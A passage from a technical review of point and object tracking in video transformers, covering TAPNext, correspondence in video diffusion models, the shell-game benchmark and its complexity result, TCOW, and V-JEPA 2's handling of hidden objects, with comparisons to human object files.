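
Matching needs features that are distinctive and stay similar as the point moves. Motion energy works without either property, but only when movements between frames are small. The two methods therefore tend to fail on different stimuli.

| Stimulus | Matching | Motion energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels | Several locations match equally well | Gives the right direction for steps under 8 pixels |
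| A distinctive object that jumps 64 pixels | Works if the search reaches that far | Fails unless the pattern's cycle is over 128 pixels |
| Sparse random dots | Each dot looks like the others | Can combine weak signals from many dots |
| An object that moves into shade | Works if the features ignore brightness | Response falls with contrast |
| A blank surface | No distinctive features | No response |

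Motion energy also gives no direct way to follow a point for long. A system could add up the estimated movements between frames, but the errors would add up too. An error of half a pixel per frame, always in the same direction, becomes 50 pixels after 100 frames. Matching each frame directly with the first avoids this drift, although the point may look different in later frames.

### How TAPNext follows a point

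The best evidence that a factorized model can find correspondences comes from TAPNext, the recurrent point tracker. Given a point's coordinates in one frame, it predicts where the point is in the other frames and whether it is visible. Zholus and colleagues gave it no cost volume, search window or other component designed for tracking.

Each frame of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 1,024 image tokens, one for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In the frame where the user chose a point, the point's token encodes its coordinates. In every other frame, the point's token starts as the same learned placeholder, which the network has to replace with information about the point.

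The point token initially contains no information about what the point looks like. One way for the network to find the point takes two layers:

1. The first recurrent step carries the coordinates forward in time. In the starting frame, spatial attention can use them to read the features of the patch at that location.
2. The second recurrent step carries those features to the point's tokens in later frames. Spatial attention can then compare them with every patch in each frame.

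Because the memory follows the point, the comparison does not need the two-step route that TimeSformer's fixed patch tokens require. TAPNext's success shows that a good tracker can separate spatial and temporal processing, but not that fixed patch tokens alone would be enough.

To produce coordinates, TAPNext assigns probabilities to 256 horizontal and 256 vertical positions. It finds the most likely position on each axis and averages only the positions within 20 steps of it. In the example with two balls, a similar rule would select one ball instead of a point between them.

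### Tracking scores

The usual position score is the percentage of visible points that a tracker places within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of the correct location, averaged over the five distances. The table gives this score for two sets of real videos, DAVIS and Kinetics. BootsTAPNext is TAPNext with further training on real videos, and *TAPNext++* retrains it on longer sequences.

| Tracker | DAVIS | Kinetics |
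|---|---|---|
| TAPNet, an early tracker with a cost volume | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| CoTracker3 | 76.9% | 67.8% |
| TAPNext, trained on synthetic video only | 76.6% | 67.9% |
| BootsTAPNext | 78.5% | 70.6% |
| TAPNext++ | 79.9% | 68.7% |

TAPNext tracks points about as well as CoTracker3, which has matching built in. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because TAPNext was trained on 500,000 synthetic videos, while CoTracker3 was trained on about 6,000 synthetic videos and some real ones.

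Zholus and colleagues also replaced the recurrent step with temporal attention, which makes the model closer to TimeSformer. On the first 24 frames, the length used in training, this version scored 68.4% on average Jaccard, which combines position and visibility, and the recurrent version scored 70.0%. On full-length videos, the temporal attention version scored 17.3% and the recurrent version scored 55.0%. Temporal attention can therefore support point tracking, but in this experiment it did not generalise to longer videos.

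The recurrent version has a similar problem with much longer videos. BootsTAPNext begins to lose points after about 150 frames even when every frame is the same still image, according to *TAPNext++*. Nothing moves in this test, so the likely cause is a fading memory of the starting point. Training on 240-frame videos extended the memory to about 600 frames without changing the architecture.

### Three patterns in TAPNext's attention

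Zholus and colleagues made pictures of the spatial attention from point tokens to image patches and described three kinds of head:

- A **cost-volume-like head** appears to compare the point with patches across the frame.
- A **coordinate-based head** appears to read the image at particular coordinates.
- A **motion-cluster head** appears to read from regions that move together.

Attention between point tokens was strong when the points were on objects that moved together. In one video, the attention links between points on different objects disappeared when the objects began to move independently.

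These descriptions rest on pictures, which allow other explanations. If an early head has already found the ball, a later head that only reads the image at the estimated coordinates would also attend to the ball, and its picture would look like a successful match. To distinguish this from matching by appearance, researchers could swap the features of two patches while keeping the estimated coordinates fixed. A head that matches appearance should then attend to the features at their new location.

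The attention between points is similarly ambiguous. Points on one object usually look alike and lie close together, so the model could link them without using motion. The links that disappeared when objects separated are better evidence that it uses motion, although the distance between the points also changed.

In ablations on a smaller version of the model, which had an average Jaccard of 55.0%, removing the classification of coordinates lowered the score to 44.7%, and using patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered it to 49.7%. These results show that smaller patches and coordinate classification both help. Zholus and colleagues did not remove any of the three kinds of head, so it is unknown how much tracking depends on each one.

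In a further experiment, a separately trained version of TAPNext received complete point tracks but only the opening frames of a video, and had to reconstruct the remaining frames. It reproduced regions with tracked points accurately and filled most other regions with average colours. The architecture can therefore carry appearance along a track, but this version may do so differently from the original tracker.

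### Help from neighbouring points

Matching a single point is hard on a blank surface, but neighbouring points may have clearer matches, so CoTracker tracks many points together. It first computes matching scores, then uses attention to refine the tracks. No one seems to have analysed its attention across time and between tracks the way Zholus and colleagues analysed TAPNext.

TAPNext also benefits from neighbouring points. When it tracked one requested point at a time, adding a grid of extra points helped, and the points close to the requested one helped most. With the extra points, it scored 76.1% for position on DAVIS, compared with 76.6% when it tracked all the requested points together. In an example from *TAPNext++*, CoTracker3 lost stationary points on a table without texture, while TAPNext++ kept them. TAPNext++ could have used position or neighbouring points to make up for the lack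 of texture.

### Matches inside video generators

Unlike TAPNext, which learned from videos labelled with the correct tracks, video generators are trained without such labels, but they still have to keep objects consistent from frame to frame. In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) used a method they call DiffTrack to look for point matches in generators with joint attention.

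The researchers generated 100 videos with CogVideoX-2B, half showing moving objects and half showing still scenes with a moving camera. They used CoTracker to produce the reference tracks. For each layer and each stage of generation, they took the query vector of a point in the first frame and found the most similar key in every later frame.

Matching queries with keys located points more accurately than matching the attention layers' output features. A few of the 30 layers produced the clearest matches, and the 20 best combinations of layer and generation stage all used the same layer. Accuracy improved as the model removed noise from the video, then fell slightly near the end.

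A match can be accurate without affecting the video, so Nam and colleagues also measured how strongly each point attended to its match and how much of its attention went to other frames. Some layers matched points accurately but gave about half their attention to the text prompt, which limited the influence of the matches. Other layers attended strongly to the point's original location in each later frame instead of its new one.

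The same method can track points in real videos without training on tracks. Its position score on DAVIS was 46.3% with CogVideoX-2B and 46.9% with the larger CogVideoX-5B, compared with 42.1% for the image encoder DINOv2. These results are well below TAPNext's, but the generators were not trained to output a point's location.

Joint attention alone does not guarantee good matches. A version of CogVideoX-2B trained further to animate a still image scored only 16.4%. Nam and colleagues attribute the low score to training that favours preserving the first frame and produces little movement.

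They also tested whether the matching layers affect generated motion. At each stage they ran the model normally and again with attention between frames set to zero in three of these layers. They then moved the model's prediction away from the damaged version:

guided prediction = normal + s · (normal − damaged)

where s controls the strength of the correction. In comparisons by 25 people, 85% of responses preferred the motion in the guided videos for CogVideoX-2B, and 59% did for CogVideoX-5B. This supports a causal role for the layers. It does not isolate point matching, because attention between frames also carries information about colour, shape and position.

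### Heads that match a point, an object or a place

A layer's average can hide differences between its heads. Yuan, Yang and colleagues examined individual heads in Wan2.1, another generator with joint attention, in *When and What to Match in Diffusion-Based Point Tracking* (2026). They used synthetic videos with known tracks and selected 30,768 cases in which a point had moved at least 64 pixels.

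The table describes three representative heads. The first two columns of figures show how often the strongest response fell within 16 pixels of a location. The last column shows how much of the object had a strong response, averaged over cases where the object was large enough to measure.

| Head | Near the correct point | Near the original coordinates | Share of object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
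| Point head | 88.0% | not reported | 18.9% |
| Object head | 58.4% | not reported | 68.6% |
| Position head | not reported | 100% | 0.6% |

These heads resemble the three patterns in TAPNext, and the evidence for them includes measurements as well as pictures. The object head matches less closely, because it could select an object by its appearance without using its motion. The figures describe chosen examples, so they do not show how common each type of head is. In the one case that Yuan and colleagues examined across layers, most layers had both a head that found the point and a head that stayed at the point's original coordinates.

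Combining all the heads in a layer mixes these signals. In every layer of Wan2.1 and of HunyuanVideo 1.5, a similar generator, at least one head located points more accurately than the whole layer did.

Yuan and colleagues also found that comparing keys with keys worked better than comparing queries with keys. The position scores, averaged over all 360 heads of Wan2.1, were 49.4% for key-key comparisons and 37.4% for query-key comparisons. This qualifies the DiffTrack result because attention compares queries with keys. Comparing keys with each other can therefore reveal information about correspondence that the head does not use in that form.

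Position encoding explains some of the errors. Wan2.1 rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's location, and the angle changes faster with location for some pairs than for others. When a point moves far, the fast pairs can end up at very different angles even if the point looks the same. Removing the fastest pairs when comparing queries with keys made tracking worse for points less than 16 pixels from their starting place and better for points at least 128 pixels away.

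Video generators often compress several frames into one internal frame, which may represent an earlier moment than its nominal time. In Wan2.1 the delay was about 1.2 frames, and correcting for it raised the selected head's score on DAVIS from 50.1% to 60.3%. A head with useful features can therefore score poorly if they are read at the wrong time.

With all their corrections, Yuan and colleagues reached 65.4% on DAVIS, compared with 78.2% for BootsTAPNext. In *TrackCraft3R*, Nam, Koo and colleagues (2026) retrained Wan2.1 to follow every pixel of the first frame in three dimensions. Their attention maps show first-frame tokens attending to the same physical points in later frames, but only after the model was trained on tracks.

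### Comparing joint and factorized generators

In *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking*, Son, An and colleagues (2025) tested several generators and encoders at the same feature resolution. One was Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), which has separate spatial and temporal attention. The table gives the models' position scores on DAVIS and on the still and fast-moving points of ITTO-MOSE, a harder set of videos.

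| Model | Attention across frames | DAVIS | Still points | Fast points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | Joint | 49.7% | 48.0% | 23.3% |
| CogVideoX-2B | Joint | 48.2% | 47.1% | 18.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | Joint | 45.3% | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | Joint | 43.0% | 37.5% | 14.7% |
| SVD, 1.5 billion parameters | Separate | 37.8% | 35.1% | 15.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Joint | 40.1% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
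| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | None | 42.6% | 30.2% | 22.3% |

Son and colleagues cite joint attention as one reason the other generators do better than SVD on DAVIS. If direct comparison between displaced patches were the main advantage, it should help most with fast movement. But CogVideoX-2B scores 12.0 higher than SVD on still points and only 3.2 higher on fast ones. The smaller Wan2.1, which is closest to SVD in size, does no better than SVD on fast points.

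DINOv3 has no attention across frames, yet it matches fast points better than most of the generators do. Good image features may therefore matter more than the attention pattern in this test. SVD also differs from the joint generators in its training data and in its use of a U-Net, a network that processes the picture at several resolutions. A fair test of the attention pattern would train two generators that differ only in that pattern.

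### Temporal attention at a fixed location

The temporal step of many factorized generators cannot directly match a ball across frames once it has moved to another location. But the attention maps from all locations together can still contain information about the ball's path.

Suppose a ball crosses four locations in four frames, and temporal attention links frames that look alike. At each location, the three frames that show background attend to each other, while the frame with the ball attends mainly to itself. The table shows which frame stands out at each location.

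| Location | Ball moving right | Ball moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame 1 | Frame 4 |
| 2 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
| 3 | Frame 3 | Frame 2 |
| 4 | Frame 4 | Frame 1 |

Comparing the maps of neighbouring locations shows which side the ball came from, though a single location's map does not. This information exists even if no head matches the ball across locations.

This could explain how *MotionClone* (Ling, Bu and colleagues, 2024) copied motion between videos with AnimateDiff, a factorized generator. During generation, the method adjusted the unfinished video to make its temporal attention maps more like those of a reference video. Matching every weight reproduced only coarse movement. In the paper's visual examples, the motion was closer to the reference when the method matched only the strongest weight for each location and frame.

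Ling and colleagues conclude that the strongest weights drive motion. Their intervention shows that constraining the maps can change how things move, but it does this by changing the whole unfinished video. Other layers may therefore compute the movement, while the maps only reflect it.

*MotionMatcher* uses temporal attention maps to represent rotation and changes of shape. An object can rotate or change shape while staying in place, so attention at a fixed location suits these motions. To represent where objects are, the method adds maps that link parts of the picture to words in the prompt.

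Temporal attention may also smooth video by averaging frames, which is simpler than representing motion. *AnimateZero* describes AnimateDiff's temporal attention this way. *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention for Lightweight Video Generation with Stable Diffusion* (2026) reports that removing the temporal modules from another generator lowered a measure of consistency between frames from 0.980 to 0.777. Smoothing and accurate matching could each make frames more consistent, so this result does not distinguish between them.

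In *SG-I2V*, Namekata, Bahmani and colleagues (2024) looked more directly for correspondence in SVD. They reduced its features to a few main components and displayed these as colours. Early in generation, the colours within the same object were only weakly similar across frames. They suggest that attention at a fixed location may not be enough to link an object's features as it moves.

Without retraining the model, they then changed the spatial step so that patches in every frame attended to the first frame instead of their own. Each object's features became much more similar across frames. SVD's spatial queries and keys therefore seem able to match objects between frames when patches can attend from one frame to another. But some of the similarity is automatic, because the change builds every frame's features from the same first-frame values.

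## Keeping track of an object's identity

Matching by appearance fails when two objects look the same. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and shuffles them. Every cup in the last frame matches the ball's cup in the first frame equally well, so a viewer can find the ball only by following its cup through the whole shuffle. Vision scientists study this ability with displays in which following the objects is the only way to tell them apart.

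### Visual indexes and object files

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) introduced the standard laboratory test, multiple-object tracking, in *Tracking multiple independent targets*. Seven students kept their eyes on a square in the middle of a screen with ten identical white crosses. While the crosses were still, one to five of them flashed to mark them as targets. All ten then moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. When a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, the students had to press a key if that cross was a target.

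Once the crosses were moving, the targets differed from the rest only in their histories. Even with five targets to track, the students responded correctly to 85.6% of the flashes on targets.

Participants could in principle have tracked the targets by moving their attention quickly from one to the next and updating a stored list of positions. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm used speeds and distances at which, by their calculation, this strategy would be at most about 40% accurate. Participants were 87% accurate, which suggests that people follow several targets in parallel. Pylyshyn and Storm proposed that the visual system has a small number of indexes, internal pointers that each stick to one object as it moves. An index lets later processes refer to its object, for example to work out whether it is above another one, but doesn't describe the object.

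In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed a richer record, the object file. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines it as a representation that keeps referring to an object over time and retains the object's current and recent features. Treisman explains in *Mind in a Bind* (Association for Psychological Science) that the presence of something at a particular place and time is enough to open a file, which the visual system updates when the object moves or changes.

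The usual evidence for object files comes from displays in which two boxes each briefly show a letter. The letters vanish, the boxes move, and one letter reappears. People tend to name it faster if it reappears in the box that held it than in the other box, although they saw both letters equally recently. They therefore seem to associate each letter with a particular box as it moves.

In these experiments, an object's path usually matters more than its appearance. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) explain that this priority follows directly from object-file theory, in which each object receives a marker for its position. *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) describes an earlier experiment in which the naming advantage appeared when a continuous path linked the objects, but not when they shared only surface features. But the 2010 study found that abruptly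 changing an object's features can disrupt the advantage, so appearance has some influence.

Researchers disagree about how many objects people can follow. Pylyshyn's later work put the number of indexes at four or five. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* cites experiments from *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007), in which people tracked eight slow objects with 94% accuracy. The highest speed at which people could track objects well fell smoothly as the number of targets rose. This fits a shared resource better than a fixed set of indexes.

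Knowing which objects are targets is also easier than knowing which target is which. According to the review *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, people typically track three or four objects as a set but only one or two when they must keep track of each one's identity. In one of Pylyshyn's experiments, people who had tracked for ten seconds picked out the targets with 70% accuracy but identified individual targets with only 30% accuracy. A network that marks "the target" in every frame has therefore done only the easier task.

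### Signs of an object file in a network

These findings suggest several tests for a video transformer. Each has a simpler explanation that an experiment would have to rule out.

| Property of an object file | Test | Simpler way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| History distinguishes lookalikes | Let two identical objects cross, then ask which is which | Guess from typical paths |
| The record survives a gap | Hide the object and read out its position | Repeat the last visible position |
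| The record moves with the object | Put the object in a box and move the box | Follow the visible box |
| Features stay attached to one object | Show a letter on one of two identical boxes, move both and ask which had it | Remember where the letter appeared |
| The network uses the record | Exchange the internal records of two objects and check whether the answers change places | Exchange other information stored with them |

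A capacity limit is less useful as a test for object files. People can track only about four objects, but nothing in a transformer's design imposes that limit, so a network could have object files without it.

### The shell game

The shuffled cups show how identity tracking differs from matching. If frames are close together in time, each cup moves only a short way between them, so the nearest cup in the next frame is the same cup. Liu and Lee (2026) state in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that if no object moves more than d between frames and any two objects are always at least Δ apart, position alone gives an unambiguous match as long as 2d < Δ.

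The network then has to combine these small matches in the right order. Suppose the ball starts under the left cup, and the left and middle cups swap, then the middle and right, then the left and middle again. The ball moves to the middle, then to the right, and stays there. If the middle and right cups swap first, followed by the two swaps of left and middle, the ball stays on the left, moves to the middle and returns to the left. Both sequences contain the same swaps, so a network that detects every swap but loses their order cannot find the ball.

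Liu and Lee built a test called VET-Bench from 50 computer-generated videos of cups and 50 of face-down playing cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows five swaps among three identical objects. After the opening, no single frame shows where the hidden ball or chosen card is. Liu and Lee used the test on models that answer questions about video.

Liu and Lee also checked the shell games in the Perception Test, an existing set of real videos. In some clips, the cups are transparent or look different from one another, so a model can find the ball without following anything. So they kept only the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap. The table gives accuracy on these clips and on VET-Bench.

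| Model | Real clips | VET-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 31% | 34% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 30% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 42% | 34% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 40% | 30% |

All these scores are consistent with guessing. A model that guessed on 100 questions with three options each would score between about 24% and 43% most of the time, and the range for 65 questions is wider. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the Perception Test's full set of shell games, so its success depended mostly on the easier clips. These were leading models of early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

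Most models were almost perfect when the cups did not move, but their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. They were also near chance with only two cups. Gemini-3-Pro often wrote out a plausible list of swaps and reasoned validly from one to the next, but some of the swaps had never happened, so its mistakes began in perception.

Frame sampling may explain some of the failures. Each swap lasts two seconds, which Liu and Lee consider long enough for a model that receives one frame per second. But at that rate a swap takes only two steps, so each cup must cover at least half the distance between the cups in one of them. This makes 2d at least as large as Δ, which violates Liu and Lee's own condition. Halfway through the swap, one cup is behind the other, and both are about equally far from each starting place. A model could still answer correctly if it assumed that cups always complete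 a swap. The standard TimeSformer would face the same problem, since it receives about one frame per second from ordinary video.

Molmo2, which was extensively trained to track objects, shows that a model can have this ability without using it. When Liu and Lee asked where the chosen card ended up, Molmo2 answered immediately, with near-chance accuracy. When they asked it to track the card, it wrote out the card's coordinates every half second. They then trained it on 300 short texts to write out a track like this before answering, and to answer from the track's last position. Although this training included no video, accuracy on VET-Bench rose to 91%. The remaining errors typically came from tracks that jumped from one identical object to another.

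### What the theorem on shell games says

Liu and Lee also prove a result about how hard the shell game is for any computer. In their version, the computer must decide from a video of k identical objects whether every object ends where it started. They assume that a program can easily locate the objects in each frame and that the objects satisfy the condition on movement between frames.

The proof concerns two classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them:

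- **TC⁰** contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Their gates can take many inputs and check whether most of them are 1.
- **NC¹** contains problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Liu and Lee prove that the shell game is NC¹-complete for five or more objects, which means it belongs to the class NC¹ and is as hard as any problem in that class. To show that it belongs to NC¹, they find the rearrangement between each pair of neighbouring frames and combine these rearrangements in pairs, over repeated rounds. Each round halves the number left, so a video with 1,000 frame-to-frame rearrangements needs ten rounds.

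To show that the shell game is as hard as any problem in NC¹, Liu and Lee start from a problem already known to be NC¹-complete. The task is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five items cancels out. They turn each swap into a short piece of video in which two objects pass each other on separate rows. Anything that solves the shell game can therefore solve the list problem too.

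Earlier work showed that circuits in TC⁰ can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can solve the shell game for videos of every length in a single pass. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but no one has proved it.

The theorem doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench, which uses three objects in its main test and at most four in the others. With two objects, the task only requires working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a fixed-depth circuit can do this for any number of swaps. Fixed-depth shortcuts also exist for three and four objects.

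The theorem also does not rule out success on short clips, even with five objects. TimeSformer's standard clip has 8 frames and therefore 7 changes between frames, which take three rounds to combine. The 96-frame version has 95 changes, which take seven rounds. Both versions have 12 layers, which is more than the number of rounds in either case.

A model with separate spatial and temporal attention could, in principle, still keep track of objects' identities. The spatial step could give every token in a frame a map of which of the 196 patches contain a cup. The temporal step could then bring in the previous frame's map from the same location, and the MLPs could compute how the cups had moved. A rearrangement of five objects fits in a 5 by 5 table of zeros and ones. Combining two such tables takes 125 checks of whether two entries are both 1, which an MLP with about 3,000 hidden units can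 easily do. Since every location has the same information, later rounds of combining tables need only temporal attention.

Training may still fail to find such weights. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 shell-game videos at 8 frames per second, giving it only the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the videos, its accuracy was still at chance. They compare this with learning to tell odd from even, because one missed swap changes the answer and so a partly correct method earns little or no reward.

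They conclude that models need to write out intermediate positions, and suggest that people's eye movements serve a similar purpose by updating a record as the cups move. Pylyshyn and Storm's results count against the suggestion about eye movements. Their software ended a trial if a student's eyes moved more than 2 degrees from the central square, yet the students tracked five targets well.

### TCOW, a tracker built on TimeSformer

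The best evidence about identity tracking in a factorized model comes from TCOW, which Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, designed to follow objects that go out of sight. TCOW is a TimeSformer with divided attention. Its designers made three main changes:

1. The input has a fourth channel beside the three colours, which marks the pixels of the target object in the first frame.
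2. Temporal attention reads only the current frame and earlier ones, so the model can't use an object's later reappearance to work out where it was.
3. The output is three masks for every frame. One covers the target, including its hidden parts. The others cover the object in front of it and the outermost container around it.

Van Hoorick and colleagues trained TCOW on 3,600 simulated scenes of falling and colliding household objects. The simulator supplied the full outline of every object even when another object hid it, so TCOW learned directly from the correct positions of hidden objects.

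The table shows how well the predicted masks overlap with the correct ones. The "random" scenes resemble the training data. In the "container" scenes, an object falls into a container, and then a sliding box pushes the container away. The researchers trained AOT, a tracker that relies on matching appearance, on the same scenes. The last two rows show results for simple rules that use the simulator's correct masks until the target disappears.

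| Method | Hidden target, random scenes | Hidden target, container scenes | Container, container scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCOW | 16.6% | 16.0% | 78.2% |
| TCOW, trained on visible pixels only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 76.3% |
| AOT | 6.8% | 2.5% | No separate mask |
| Keep the last visible position | 10.1% | 10.2% | No mask |
| Continue at the last visible speed | 15.6% | 10.8% | No mask |

In the random scenes, TCOW located hidden targets only slightly better than a rule that continues their last movement, though the rule had perfect information until the target vanished. The container scenes are more informative because the target changes course after it disappears. TCOW clearly outperformed both rules there, which suggests that it uses the container's movement to estimate where the hidden object is. An overlap of 16% is low, but many of the targets are small, so even a slight position error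 greatly reduces the overlap.

TCOW located the container much more accurately than it located the target. To find the container, it must detect which one the object entered, but it does not need to estimate the hidden object's outline, since it did almost as well when it had learned only from visible pixels. Once the object is inside, TCOW could follow the container by its appearance without storing any information about the object.

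A test with identical cups would distinguish these possibilities. Van Hoorick and colleagues tested TCOW on 14 real shell-game clips from the Perception Test, where its container masks had an average overlap of 7.6% with the correct masks. They report that shuffled cups were especially hard to track when they looked the same. A tracker that relies on appearance would have the same difficulty. But TCOW was trained on simulated scenes that did not deliberately include shuffles, so its failure doesn't show that divided attention prevents identity tracking.

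One small test suggests that TCOW does more than recognise kinds of object. In one video someone puts a toy duck inside a mug, and in another they put it behind the mug. TCOW correctly marked the mug as a container only in the first video, although the mug hides the duck in both.

### Finding concepts inside TCOW

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) examined TCOW's internal activity with a method called VTCD. The method groups a network's activity into recurring patterns, which the researchers call concepts and which people then interpret. Most probes instead look for a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance.

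The method works in four steps:

1. Run 30 videos through the network and record the key vectors in every attention head.
2. Divide each video into about 12 connected regions of space and time whose keys are similar. One region might follow a mug through several frames. (Kowal and colleagues call these regions tubelets, but they are much larger than the tubelets that become single tokens.)
3. Average the keys in each region and group similar regions from different videos. Each group is a concept.
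4. Measure how much the network depends on each concept by removing many of them at once.

The last step is unusual. Removing a single concept hardly changes a transformer's output, because other heads carry similar information. VTCD therefore removes a random set of concepts from all layers, measures the loss in performance, and repeats this thousands of times. The importance of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) · Σ (original score − score after removal)

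where K is the number of trials and the sum includes only the trials that removed concept i. A concept that often coincides with large losses gets a high score. For TCOW, Kowal and colleagues used 8,000 trials.

Kowal and colleagues describe a progression through TCOW's layers. Early concepts divide the video by position and time, regardless of what it shows. Middle-layer concepts pick out containers, falling objects and collisions. Late concepts follow an object while something hides it. The most important concept, in layer five, covers both the target and similar-looking objects near it in the picture. The next most important, in layer nine, covers the target throughout the video. They infer that TCOW first identifies possible confusions and then resolves them.

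They compared the best-fitting concepts with the correct masks to check these descriptions. As a baseline, they used concepts made from random crops of the video instead of from regions with similar keys.

| Source of the mask | Target | Object in front | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-crop concepts | 3.0% | 31.5% | 43.3% |
| VTCD concepts | 19.2% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| TCOW's output | 36.8% | 76.8% | 78.2% |

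The best VTCD concept for containers overlaps with the correct mask almost as well as TCOW's own output does, but the best concept for the target scores only about half as high as the output. But containers are usually visible, so a concept can outline one without encoding that anything is inside. The target scores average over all frames, visible and hidden, so they do not measure how well any concept follows a hidden object. The only evidence that concepts do this is a set of example videos.

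The importance scores only partly fit the proposed progression. On average, layer three mattered most and the last layer least, although the late layers are supposed to handle hidden objects. Removing an early concept disturbs every later layer, which raises that concept's score. Removal also sets activity to zero in many places at once, which can itself disrupt the network. The scores rank concepts better than removing one at a time does, but for TCOW a simpler gradient-based method worked about as well.

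Kowal and colleagues also looked for concepts that TCOW shares with two versions of VideoMAE, which has joint attention, and with InternVideo, which learned from video and text. Concepts counted as shared if they covered largely the same parts of the same videos. Among the most important concepts, they found 40 sets of four, one from each model, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. Part of this difference arises because the search kept only sets with an overlap above 15%.

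In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects. All except TCOW, whose simulated training scenes contained no hands, also had concepts for hands. The shared object concepts suggest that joint and divided attention can lead to similar groupings of the picture, though the models may compute them differently. A concept can also follow a visible object by appearance alone.

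### What V-JEPA 2 retains of a hidden ball

Unlike TCOW, most video encoders are not trained on the positions of hidden objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2 tracks hidden objects anyway. This joint-attention model pairs its encoder with a predictor that predicts the encoder's representation of missing regions.

In the test scenes, a ball moves across a textured background. At a chosen moment it either continues or vanishes, and from then on Xie and Alanwar withhold every token along its path. The predictor estimates the missing part from the rest of the video. They then compare its prediction with the encoder's representations of two complete videos, one with the ball and one without, and record which is closer. Each prediction slot covers two frames, or 0.27 seconds.

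The table gives the share of 60 scenes in which the middle-sized V-JEPA 2 model's prediction was closer to the video with the ball. The control scenes never contained a ball. "Copy" replaces the prediction with the last visible tokens from the same place.

| Seconds since the ball was visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving ball, control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
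| Moving ball, copy | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary ball, control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

The predictor lost the moving ball almost immediately and kept the stationary one only some of the time. For the moving ball, it did worse than copying the last view. In another test, a box closed over the ball and opened again about half a second later. The prediction was closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in only 5% of scenes, whether the box moved or stayed still.

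The predictor kept some information about the moving ball, but after half a second its output resembled an empty background more than a ball. On a scale where 0 is the video without the ball and 1 is the video with it, the prediction scored 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the control.

The encoder retained much more. For the full 3.5 seconds after a box closed, a linear probe could detect with 91% to 100% accuracy whether the ball was inside. But joint attention lets the box's tokens in late frames attend directly to early frames, where the ball was still visible. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network carries a record forward from frame to frame. In a model with divided attention, the tokens of a box that had moved would have to get this information by the indirect two-step route.

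The predictor's failure also depends on how much of the surrounding picture it receives. V-JEPA 2 normally trains with about 90% of the video missing, but most of the picture was visible in the main test. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings as well, the middle-sized version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the smaller and larger ones still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The middle-sized predictor apparently made more use of the past when little of the current picture was available.

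Brief training can remove the failure. After 3,000 training steps on simulated boxes, the predictor placed the ball inside the box in every scene, even after almost three seconds, and never did so in the controls. Xie and Alanwar describe this as a learned expectation rather than a flexible memory. In a different test, the final frames showed that a moving ball had gone, but the retrained predictor still filled most of the earlier gap with a ball. The box training also raised V-JEPA 2's score on a benchmark of possible and impossible events, but training without any box task raised it by about as much. Success on such benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a network remembers hidden objects.

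Two other models had similar difficulties. The large version of VideoMAE reconstructed the largest hidden ball for only 0.3 seconds, and smaller balls hardly at all. Cosmos-Predict1, which predicts a video's tokens in sequence, assigned a higher probability to a ball reappearing from a stationary box if the ball had gone into the box than if it had left the scene. It did not do so when the box moved. Neither model has factorized attention, and all the main tests used simple computer-drawn scenes.

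### Whether any of these records is an object file

TAPNext's point tokens are the closest match to Pylyshyn's indexes. Its motion-cluster heads seem to link these tokens to regions that move together. But the tokens are built into the network by design, and each one follows a point rather than a whole object.

TCOW has no such token and keeps track of the target among ordinary patch tokens. To some extent, it follows the target inside a moving container. This is the best evidence that divided attention can support a record of an object that persists after it disappears from view. The record falls short of an object file in two ways. TCOW seems to lose the target when cups look alike, which is when a tracker should rely more on history than on appearance. It also follows only one marked object per run, so its results show only that it can distinguish a target from everything else.

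V-JEPA 2's encoder can represent what a box contains, but Xie and Alanwar's scenes have only one ball. A network could pass their test by representing that a ball is in a certain place, without representing which ball it is. So none of the networks in these studies has met the full definition of an object file.

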